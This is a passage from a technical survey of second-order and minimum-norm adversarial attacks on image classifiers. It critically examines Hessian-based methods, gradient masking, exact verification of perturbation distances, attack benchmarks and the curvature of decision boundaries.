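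A more basic problem is that multiplying the gradient g by H⁻¹ shrinks its components along strongly curved directions, which a small perturbation should favour to raise the loss. This is why H⁻¹g did worse than the plain gradient in the worked example.

On a ReLU network, the direction of H⁻¹g can be worked out exactly. H has no true inverse, so an accurate solver returns the shortest v that satisfies Hv = g. If the logits' gradients are linearly independent, substituting H = JᵀPJ and g = Jᵀ(p − y) gives PJv = p − y, which holds when the logit of every wrong class gains exactly 1/pₜ on that of the true class. The Newton direction therefore moves the image towards all the wrong classes at the same rate, however far behind they are, even though an attack needs only one of them to overtake the true class.

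If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and their gradients are perpendicular with length 1, the nearest decision boundary is 0.707 away. Moving along the loss gradient reaches it after 0.732, and moving along the Newton direction reaches it after 0.816. With ten classes and gradients of the same kind, the Newton direction needs a perturbation 34% longer than the minimum. These figures are for the exact Newton direction, so better numerical methods would not fix the attack. With two classes, the Newton direction H⁻¹g is parallel to the gradient, so the problem disappears.

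### Moving along the top eigenvector

Virtual adversarial training needs the Hessian because the divergence it maximises has zero gradient at the original image. The best small ℓ2 perturbation is therefore the top eigenvector of the Hessian, JᵀPJ, scaled to length ε.

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* approximates this with power iteration from a random unit vector d. With one iteration, the perturbation is

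r = ε · ∇D(ξd) / ‖∇D(ξd)‖₂

where D(r) is the divergence between the predictions for x and x + r, and ξ is a small number. The 2017 paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, sets ξ to 10⁻⁶. A training step needs at most three forward and three backward passes in total, including those for the weights.

The eigenvector direction matters in practice. On CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images, a small network had a test error of 18.56% after training with random perturbations and 14.87% after training with perturbations computed by one power iteration. More iterations didn't help a larger network, which had errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four iterations. According to the 2017 paper, this means the top eigenvalue must be much larger than the second.

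That inference is too strong, because one iteration can be enough for training even when the top eigenvalue is only twice the second. On a ten-class ReLU network, only about 0.3% of a random vector's squared length lies in the directions where H is non-zero, and multiplying the vector by H once removes the rest. If the two leading eigenvalues are 10 and 5 and the random vector has equal components along their eigenvectors, the result is still 27° from the top eigenvector, but the curvature along that result is 9, or 90% of the maximum.

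An attack along the top eigenvector can use either u or −u. For a two-class linear classifier, *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* proves that the sign with the larger true divergence points towards the boundary, because the third-order term is larger on that side. For example, if the predicted class has probability 0.9 and the perturbation changes the logit gap by 0.5, the divergence is 0.0129 when the gap shrinks and 0.0099 when it grows. The quadratic model gives 0.0113 for both. In a deep network, however, small fluctuations in the class probabilities can make the divergence larger in the direction away from the boundary. The paper tests the rule of choosing the sign with the larger divergence only together with its other changes, so the rule's separate effect is unknown.

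### The Fisher-information attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, reached the same eigenvector from statistics. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to small changes in its parameters. Here the distribution is the network's prediction, and the image plays the part of the parameters. Let gₖ be the gradient of the loss that the image would have if k were the true class. The matrix is

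G = Σₖ pₖgₖgₖᵀ

Zhao and colleagues say that it differs from the matrix in the 2015 paper on virtual adversarial training. But gₖ = Jᵀ(p − eₖ), where eₖ has a 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying out the sum gives G = JᵀPJ, so the two matrices are identical. The attacks differ only in how they compute products and choose the sign. Zhao and colleagues compute

Gv = Σₖ pₖ(gₖᵀv)gₖ

which uses one gradient per class and no finite difference. They reverse the perturbation if it fails to raise the true class's loss.

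For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the calculation uses about 200 random draws from the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Sampling reduced the time per calculation from 47.8 to 3.2 seconds. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, it reduced the time from 0.28 to 0.25 seconds.

A binary search found the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction when moving in a single direction, either the eigenvector or the gradient. Using the eigenvector instead of the gradient reduced the average ℓ2 length of this perturbation from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. It also fooled slightly more images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (97.9% instead of 95.2% on CIFAR-10).

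These gains are small for the computation involved. An exact product on CIFAR-10 uses the gradients for ten classes, and an attacker could run ten PGD steps with the same computation. The almost identical results on ImageNet fit Singla and colleagues' finding that the top eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient when a network with many classes is confident.

Zhao and colleagues also found that images with a larger top eigenvalue needed smaller perturbations. Among 800 MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the required length fell roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. They treat the eigenvalue as a measure of local vulnerability, but a linear classifier produces the same pattern. If its logit gap has slope ‖w‖ and the boundary is at distance d, the top eigenvalue λ for a confidently classified image satisfies

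log λ ≈ 2 log ‖w‖ − ‖w‖d

The eigenvalue falls with distance because the softmax saturates, even though the boundary is flat. Within one network, the eigenvalue may therefore mostly measure confidence. This would explain why Yao and colleagues found no such relationship when they compared different networks, whose logits can have different scales.

Zhao and colleagues also used the 20 largest eigenvalues for each image as inputs to a detector of adversarial images. But with ten classes, the matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 11 of the 20 inputs could only have contained numerical error.

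### Networks with almost no gradient

Adversarial training can make the loss nearly flat around the training images. In *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued that the gradient then gives an attack little information, while the Hessian still indicates the directions in which the loss will rise. They started from the one-step eigenvector approximation used in virtual adversarial training. To reduce its randomness, they averaged the gradient over many copies of the current image with Gaussian noise added, then used this average in place of the usual gradient in PGD.

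They tested this on MNIST networks with an ℓ2 limit of 4.0. TRADES, in the table, is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images. Ensemble training uses adversarial examples made using other networks.

| Training method | Norm of the training examples | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | Accuracy under the second-order attack |
|---|---|---|---|
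| PGD training | ℓ∞ | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | ℓ∞ | 91.7% | 3.2% |
| Ensemble training | ℓ∞ | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| PGD training | ℓ2 | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| TRADES | ℓ2 | 91.7% | 81.7% |

The second-order attack almost eliminated the apparent ℓ2 robustness of two networks trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples. An ℓ2 limit of 4.0 allows a visible change, but even at 2.0 the attack reduced accuracy to 41.0%. Under ℓ∞ limits, it was only slightly stronger than PGD, leaving the first network with 91.3% accuracy compared with 92.5% for PGD.

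Averaging, however, removes the curvature that motivated the attack. Under the quadratic model, the gradient at a point displaced by noise d is g + Hd. Since d averages to zero, so does Hd, and only g remains. With a finite number of samples, a little of Hd remains, but its direction is random. The attack instead estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which can be useful where the original gradient is tiny or misleading, because some of the noisy points lie beyond the flat area.

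Gradient attacks had also exposed this weakness. In 2018, the DDN attack found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 1.90 on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, so half the images had an adversarial example well inside the limit of 4.0. The 92.8% in the table reflects a poor ℓ2 PGD attack more than a need for the Hessian.

Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the larger input space makes it harder for training to flatten the loss so completely.

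### Trust regions

Another approach keeps the gradient and the Hessian together in a quadratic model, but trusts the model only within a certain radius. Yao and others proposed an attack of this type in 2018. Trust-region methods in general repeat four steps:

1. Build a linear or quadratic model of the loss at the current image.
2. Find the perturbation within the radius that maximises the model.
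3. Divide the actual rise in loss by the rise that the model predicted.
4. Increase the radius if the ratio is close to 1. If it is much smaller, reduce the radius and, if necessary, discard the step.

For a quadratic model with an ℓ2 radius, the solution to the second step is the one from the previous section, μ(I − μH)⁻¹g, with μ chosen to give the required length.

The ratio test matters because the cross-entropy loss becomes nearly linear once the network is confidently wrong. For an image on the boundary of a two-class linear classifier whose logit gap has slope 1, the loss has slope 0.5 and curvature 0.25. For a step of length 1 into the wrong class, the quadratic model predicts a rise of 0.625, and the true rise is 0.620. For a step of length 10, it predicts 17.5, but the true rise is 9.3. The ratio of true to predicted rise is then 0.53, so the method would reduce the radius.

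The radius rule is also useful without a Hessian. An attack can model the logit gap instead of the loss, and on a ReLU network the exact Hessian of that gap is zero almost everywhere. The quadratic model is then linear, and the trust-region step becomes a gradient step whose length adjusts automatically. On such networks, a trust-region attack's success could come entirely from its control of the step size.

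### The Hessian-free attack

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, returned to H⁻¹g with a different solver and many more steps. "Hessian-free" means that the attack uses Hessian-vector products without storing the matrix. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current image.
2. Use finite differences to compute products of H with successive vectors, starting from g.
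3. Combine the resulting vectors into an approximate solution of Hv = g.
4. Take a step along v and project the image back into the allowed set.

The derivation sets the slope of the quadratic model to zero, which gives the step −H⁻¹g. When H has no negative eigenvalues, this step leads towards a minimum of the loss. The attack drops the minus sign, which raises the loss but still favours the directions with the least curvature.

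The solver is GMRES, a method for general matrices. A Hessian is symmetric wherever the second derivatives are continuous, so a method for symmetric matrices, such as the one Yao and colleagues used, would need less memory.

The follow-up by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, has the same design and main results, but justifies GMRES by wrongly describing the Hessian as non-symmetric. All attacks were limited to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and the table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks under each attack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

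| Dataset | Training examples | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Hessian-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 42.9% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 45.4% | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian-free attack | 54.7% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | PGD | 55.4% | 48.7% | 40.3% |

On the PGD-trained networks, the Hessian-free attack lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than AutoAttack did on CIFAR-10 and by 8.4 points more on ImageNet-100. These would be unusually large gains. Melamed and colleagues gained at most 0.07 points on nine robust networks by improving AutoAttack's choice of target classes. On the network trained with Hessian-free examples, AutoAttack was stronger.

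The MNIST results from the same experiments are hard to reconcile with other work. With a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, one sign step reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 97.8% to 0.07%. Yao and colleagues used a step three times as large, and their network's accuracy was still 60.4%. The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the data scaling or the implementation, which could also affect the other results.

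Qian and colleagues report that their attack converges in fewer than four iterations, while PGD takes 7 or 20. But at the accuracy settings they recommend, each iteration of their attack needs 65 to 117 Hessian-vector products on CIFAR-10 and 746 to 1,324 on ImageNet, and each product takes another gradient. Three iterations on CIFAR-10 therefore use about 200 to 350 gradients, enough for 10 to 17 runs of 20-step PGD from different starting points. The experiments don't compare the attack with that many PGD runs. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the number of iterations is an incomplete measure of computation, and reports that the attack took an hour longer than AutoAttack on all of CIFAR-10, using an RTX 3090 graphics card.

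The number of Hessian-vector products also casts doubt on what the attack computes. On a ten-class ReLU network, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, and g lies in the span of their eigenvectors. With exact products, GMRES would therefore need at most nine, but on CIFAR-10 it needed 22 even at the loosest setting. Rounding errors or ReLU kinks must have affected the finite differences, so the vector that worked in these experiments may not have been close to H⁻¹g. Comparing the attack with random combinations of the same gradients would show whether the Hessian equation matters.

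### Flat maxima and transfer to other networks

Some attacks use curvature to fool a network that the attacker can't inspect. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network whose gradients are available, and then tries them on the target. Repeated gradient steps can fit the examples too closely to the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues made examples on a ResNet-50 for their benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026). One gradient-sign step fooled that network on 49.2% of images, and ten steps fooled it on 99.6%. But on 12 other networks and defences, one step succeeded 28.7% of the time on average and ten steps 21.7%.

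One explanation is that repeated steps end on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss, and another network doesn't have a peak in exactly the same place. If the loss stays high over a wider area, the example has a better chance of working elsewhere. A gradient-norm penalty tries to find such areas by maximising

L(x + r) − β‖∇L(x + r)‖₂

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative of this objective contains a Hessian-vector product:

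g − βHg / ‖g‖₂

Both g and H are taken at the current perturbed image. A finite difference replaces the product with a second gradient, g₊, computed a distance h further along g. The attack then follows

(1 + β/h)g − (β/h)g₊

so each step needs two gradients instead of one.

In the worked example with β = 0.05, the penalty changes the attack direction from (1, 0.2) to (0.951, 0.102), or from 11° to 6°. The smallest perturbation was at 75°, so the penalty turns the attack away from the nearest boundary. This makes the attack somewhat less efficient on the surrogate, but the penalty is meant to help find a perturbation that also works on other networks.

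The benchmark compares this penalty, under the name GNP, with other ways of modifying the gradient. It uses 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and ten iterations. The first average covers eight ordinary networks and five defences, including the ResNet-50 used to produce the examples, and the second leaves out that ResNet-50.

| Attack | Change to the basic method | Average success | Without the ResNet-50 |
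|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | none: ten sign steps | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| IE-FGSM | averages the gradient with one from a point further ahead | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| GNP | penalises the gradient norm | 43.6% | 38.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | adjusts the gradient using nearby points | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| RAP | maximises the loss at the worst nearby point | 53.6% | 49.8% |

GNP did better than momentum alone, but IE-FGSM, which uses two gradients per step, came within a point of GNP. IE-FGSM adds the gradient from further ahead, which turns the step towards the strongly curved directions, while GNP subtracts it, which turns the step away from them. Their similar results suggest that the extra gradient may help for some reason other than the penalty on curvature.

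RAP also looks for flat maxima, without using the Hessian. Before each step, it searches nearby for the point with the lowest loss, then changes the image to raise the loss there. This covers a wider area than a derivative at one point, but the inner search needs extra gradients. GRA, another gradient-based attack, averaged 67.9%, far above GNP. Wang and colleagues give every attack the same number of iterations but not the same number of gradients, so the ranking partly reflects how much computation each attack uses per step.

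## How close attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

The nearest boundary point may be much closer to the input than the one an attack finds. Researchers can measure this gap exactly only on small networks. On larger ones, they mostly compare attacks with one another.

### Gradient masking

A change to a network can stop an attack without moving the decision boundary. In the two-class linear example from the section on the Hessian, the input is at distance 2 from the boundary and the loss gradient has length 0.119. Multiplying both logits by 100 leaves the boundary in place but reduces the wrong class's probability to e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. PGD therefore never moves from this input, however large ε is, so the network looks perfectly robust.

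An attack that uses the logit gap still finds the correct distance of 2, because the gap is now 200 and dividing it by its slope of 100 gives 2.

This is an example of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. They describe several causes and a way around each:

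- A non-differentiable step or a numerical problem can make gradients missing or wrong. If the step changes the image only slightly, the attack can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass.
- A defence that adds randomness gives a different gradient each time, so the attack averages over many draws.
- A very long computation can make gradients vanish or explode, and a change of variables can avoid differentiating through it.

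These methods reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven defences, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three. PGD training, by contrast, showed no sign of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs. The rescaled classifier shows three of them clearly when the attack is PGD with cross-entropy:

| Warning sign | Rescaled classifier |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | No, both fail |
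| Attacks without access to gradients do better | Yes, an attack that uses only predicted labels works as before |
| Attacks with no size limit still fail on some images | Yes |
| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | Only if a sample happens to cross the boundary |
| A larger ε doesn't increase success | Yes |

Other researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list misses some cases of masking, so a defence that passes may still be vulnerable. A badly tuned attack can also produce a warning sign, as probably happened in Yao and colleagues' MNIST tests.

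### Exact distances in small ReLU networks

Even useful gradients can lead an attack to the wrong part of the boundary. Suppose a network has one input with no limits on its value, and changing it by r gives the logit gap

F(r) = 1 − 0.5r − 3 · max(0, −r − 0.5)

At r = 0, the gap F shrinks as r increases, so a gradient attack moves in that direction and reaches the boundary at r = 2. An exact solver checks both states of the ReLU. When the unit is off, F = 1 − 0.5r and the boundary is at r = 2. When it is on, F = 2.5 + 2.5r and the boundary is at r = −1. The smallest perturbation therefore has length 1, half the length of the one the attack found.

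With k units that could be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write all of them as one problem. If a ReLU has input s between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ s − l(1 − a)

where a must be 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal s. The rest of the network is linear, so a standard solver can minimise the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ size of the perturbation.

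The solver can find the smallest perturbation without trying every combination. It first allows each a to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem whose minimum is a lower bound on the true one. It then fixes some of the variables at 0 or 1 and discards any group of cases whose lower bound exceeds the smallest perturbation found so far. When no cases remain, that perturbation is provably the smallest.

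Units that can't switch within the search region need no variable a. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 could switch within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 units that could switch, and the solver took 136 seconds. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), an overview of the field, still says that these problems can take a lot of computation to solve.

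### How far gradient attacks were from the minimum

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) made an early comparison between an attack's perturbations and the smallest possible ones. It used Reluplex, a program that proves properties of ReLU networks. Given a distance δ, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within δ or proves that none exists. Carlini, Katz and colleagues started from the perturbation found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and used binary search to find the smallest possible δ to within 0.001.

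The tests used a fully connected MNIST network with three layers of 24 units each, and an adversarially trained version of the same network. Pairing each of ten images with its nine wrong classes gave 90 cases for each network and norm. The table includes only the cases that Reluplex finished. The last column averages the improvements in individual cases, so it differs from the change in the average distance.

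| Network | Norm | Cases finished | Average attack distance | Average exact distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The ℓ1 result for the ordinary network is based on too few cases to mean much. The finished cases may also be unrepresentative. On the ordinary network, the average ℓ∞ attack distance was 0.042 for the finished cases but 0.063 for all 90, and the attack's error on the unfinished cases is unknown.

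Individual errors could be much larger than the average. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact perturbations were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's. As in the one-input example, the gradient had first led away from the nearest adversarial example. Gradient descent found that example after a small initial step towards it, but random initial steps didn't help much. When the attack did badly for one wrong class, it often did badly for others too, so running it against more classes may not correct the error.

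Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with about 2,250 images and nine networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they took the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation found by a pool of seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and the Brendel and Bethge attack. They computed the exact minimum size with the solver of Tjeng and colleagues. On average, the pool overestimated this minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10.

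A straight-line fit predicting the exact distance from the attack distance explained over 99% of the variation, so on these networks a simple correction would remove most of the error. Faster attack settings gave almost the same accuracy and took about eight hours on a desktop computer. The full experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

These networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 ones classified only 32% to 56% of clean images correctly. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases where the solver couldn't prove it had found the minimum, and attacks might be less accurate on those.

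A small error in distance can become a large error in robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on four MNIST networks, each trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of the size in the table:

| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD most often missed images whose true distance was just below ε. An attack that overestimates every distance by 5% fails at ε = 0.4 on all images with true distances between 0.381 and 0.4. If a tenth of the test set falls in that range, the measured robust accuracy is ten points too high. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have many adversarial examples at distances just below ε, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD.

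When a network is too large for the distance to the nearest adversarial example to be computed exactly, solving a relaxed version of the problem gives a lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares such bounds with PGD's upper bounds on ten images from each dataset. PGD's bounds were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the lower bounds on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times as large on CIFAR-10. Much of this gap probably arises because the lower bounds are loose, since even on the small networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances, the best lower bound in ℓ∞ was less than half the true distance.

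### Certificates from a bound on the Hessian

For networks with smooth activations, a bound on curvature can sometimes prove that a point on the decision boundary is the nearest one to the input. Singla and Feizi (2020) developed this method for the ℓ2 norm in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the Hessian of the logit gap F, not of the loss, and ignores the limits on pixel values.

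Finding the nearest boundary point means minimising ½‖x′ − x‖² among points where F(x′) = 0. The method replaces this condition with a term that has an adjustable weight η:

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηF(x′)

On the boundary the second term is zero, so the sum equals half the squared distance. The sum's minimum over all x′ can't be larger than its value at the nearest boundary point, so for any η this minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary.

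The curvature of F can make the sum difficult to minimise. The sum's Hessian is I + η∇²F. If no eigenvalue of ∇²F exceeds K in absolute value anywhere in the input space, and η is between 0 and 1/K, this Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. The sum is then convex, so gradient descent can find its global minimum.

The method chooses the η in this range that gives the largest lower bound, then checks whether the minimising point x′ satisfies F(x′) = 0. If it does, x′ is on the boundary at a distance equal to the lower bound, so no boundary point can be nearer. Otherwise, the lower bound still holds.

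The circle from the section on minimum-norm attacks shows both outcomes. In that example, F(x) = 1 − ‖x‖², the input is (0.5, 0) and the smallest valid K is 2, so η can be up to 0.5. The best choice, η = 0.25, gives the point (1, 0), which lies on the circle, so the distance from the input to the circle is exactly 0.5. If the only known bound were K = 10, η could be at most 0.1. The minimising point would then be (0.625, 0), inside the circle, and the method would give only a lower bound of 0.37 on the distance.

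The gradient of the sum is zero at the minimising point x′, so x′ − x = −η∇F(x′). The test can therefore succeed only if the distance from x to x′ is at most ‖∇F(x′)‖/K, which favours images close to the boundary. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales both ‖∇F(x′)‖ and K by 100, so it doesn't affect the test.

Singla and Feizi applied the method to fully connected MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per hidden layer. They trained some of them with a penalty on K:

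| Layers | Clean accuracy, no penalty | Provably closest point found | Clean accuracy, with penalty | Provably closest point found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

"Closest" here means the boundary with the class that has the second-highest logit. Another class's boundary could be closer, so a full check would have to cover all nine wrong classes.

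The method doesn't scale well because its formula for K multiplies the norms of the weight matrices from layer to layer. The product is a worst case in which every layer stretches its input as much as possible in the same direction, so K overestimates the true curvature more as the network gets deeper. Without the penalty, the average certified distance fell from 0.485 with two layers to 0.0045 with four. The penalty tightens the bound, but it lowered clean accuracy by three points on the four-layer network. It also changes the geometry of the network, so the shares of 44%, 23% and 20% don't apply to ordinary networks. The method doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their second derivatives don't capture the kinks.

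### Comparing attacks with one another

For most image classifiers, researchers know neither the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation nor a tight lower bound on it. Cinà and colleagues' benchmark, AttackBench, therefore compares each attack with the best results from a pool of attacks. For every image, it keeps the smallest perturbation that any attack found within a fixed number of passes through the network. Together, these perturbations give a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier.

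An attack's optimality score depends on how close its own curve is to the frontier. Let E be the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and let A be the area under a curve between 0 and E. The score is

(ρ(0)E − A for the attack) / (ρ(0)E − A for the frontier)

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy. A score of 1 means that the attack matches the frontier at every perturbation size.

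Suppose the best known distances for five images are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1, as in the first section, and one attack finds 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3. Then ρ(0)E is 0.88, the frontier's area is 0.48 and the attack's area up to 1.1 is 0.52. The score is (0.88 − 0.52)/(0.88 − 0.48), or 90%. The attack's average distance is 0.56, which is 17% too high, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a 10% error in distance. The score also doesn't count the overestimate beyond 1.1.

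AttackBench ranks the attacks by averaging these scores over nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Besides DDN, the most consistent attacks were Auto-PGD, σ-zero and PDPGD. σ-zero is designed for ℓ0, and PDPGD alternates between updating the perturbation and updating a penalty weight. Auto-PGD took more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. Two studies that name the same attack may therefore have measured distances with very different accuracy.

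### Attack ensembles in 2026

In their July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues used a simple algorithm to choose their combinations of attacks by optimality score. It repeatedly gave more computation to whichever attack, restart or target class raised the average score most per query. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query, so a gradient takes two. The researchers built the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others.

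The table gives the number of these 13 held-out networks on which each combination matched or beat AutoAttack. The first three columns of results compare optimality over the whole curve, and the last three compare robust accuracy at the usual ε.

| Norm | Curve, 4,000 queries | Curve, 8,000 | Curve, 12,000 | Usual ε, 4,000 queries | Usual ε, 8,000 | Usual ε, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
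| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The clearest gain was in ℓ2. With 12,000 queries, the combination left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did, and on one ImageNet network it reduced accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack used at most about 7,000 queries per image on these networks, but the ℓ2 combination usually did better even with 4,000. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained stronger at the usual ε, by 0.2 points on average.

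The comparison over whole curves probably favours the new combinations, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks that they use, and AutoAttack isn't in that pool. AutoAttack also doesn't return minimum distances, so the researchers ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Comparing accuracies at the usual ε is a more direct test.

At 12,000 queries, the combinations' average optimality on the held-out networks was 98.9% in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. More computation with the same pool of attacks would therefore shrink the perturbations only slightly, but closer adversarial examples could exist that every attack in the pool misses. All of these attacks use gradients, and the researchers say their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients.

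Increasing the number of queries hardly changed the ranking of the networks. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the ranking was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Changing ε had a much larger effect. Besides the shifts on CIFAR-10 described in the first section, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two places as ε varied under the ℓ∞ norm.

Two CIFAR-10 networks show how this happens. At the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the first classified 70.3% of images correctly under attack and the second 58.9%. Their accuracy curves cross at larger perturbations, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its whole curve. Its average measured distance to the boundary is therefore slightly greater, even though more of its images have a boundary within 0.5.

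### Which geometric claims attack distances support

Failed attacks give no lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so proving that the boundary is at least 0.3 away requires an exact solver or a certificate.

Comparisons between networks are more reliable when the difference is much larger than the attack's likely error. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Carlini and colleagues solved on both of their networks, adversarial training raised the average exact distance to the boundary from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack overestimated both averages by a similar proportion, so its distances gave a factor of 4.3. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the boundary moved closer. A difference of a few percent between two networks could come entirely from the attack's error, and gradient masking in one of them can invalidate the comparison. Using several attacks, including one with a logit-based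 loss and one without gradients, reduces that risk.

Estimating which way the boundary faces requires a more accurate attack than estimating its distance. If the boundary is flat, an ℓ2 perturbation that reaches it with a length 5% above the minimum is 18° away from the perpendicular, and one 12% above the minimum is 27° away. Measurements of boundary curvature depend on how the perpendicular direction changes from point to point, so they should use the gradient of the logit gap at the boundary instead of the perturbation.

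## The curvature of decision boundaries

The gradient of the logit gap F = zₜ − zⱼ is perpendicular to the decision boundary at each point on it. If its direction changes along the boundary, the boundary is curved. Curvature determines how far an image can move at a right angle to its shortest adversarial perturbation before its label changes.

### Two measures of how a boundary bends

Let n = ∇F/‖∇F‖₂ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at some point, and let t be a unit vector that runs along the boundary there. A plane containing n and t cuts the boundary in a curve, whose curvature is

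κ(t) = −tᵀ∇²F t / ‖∇F‖₂

Because F is positive on the image's side, the minus sign makes κ(t) positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. At a distance s along t, the boundary has moved towards the image's side by about ½κ(t)s². Some papers use the opposite sign.

The squashed circle from the section on minimum-norm attacks has F(x) = 1 − x₁² − 4x₂². At its end point (1, 0), the slope of F is 2 and its second derivative along the boundary is −8, so the curvature is 4 and a circle of radius 1/4 fits the boundary there. At (0, 0.5), the slope is 4 and the second derivative is −2, so the curvature is 0.5 and the circle that fits has radius 2.

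In D dimensions, the boundary can bend differently along each of D − 1 perpendicular directions. The principal curvatures measure this bending. They are the eigenvalues of −T∇²F T/‖∇F‖₂, where T = I − nnᵀ removes any component along n. The eigenvectors are the principal directions.

Boundary curvature doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If they are all 100 times larger, ∇²F and ‖∇F‖ both grow by 100 and κ(t) stays the same, while the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian H on the boundary grows by 10,000. With two classes, the exact relation is simple. The softmax adds p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ to H, and this term is zero along every direction t in the boundary. What remains gives

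tᵀHt / ‖g‖₂ = κ(t)

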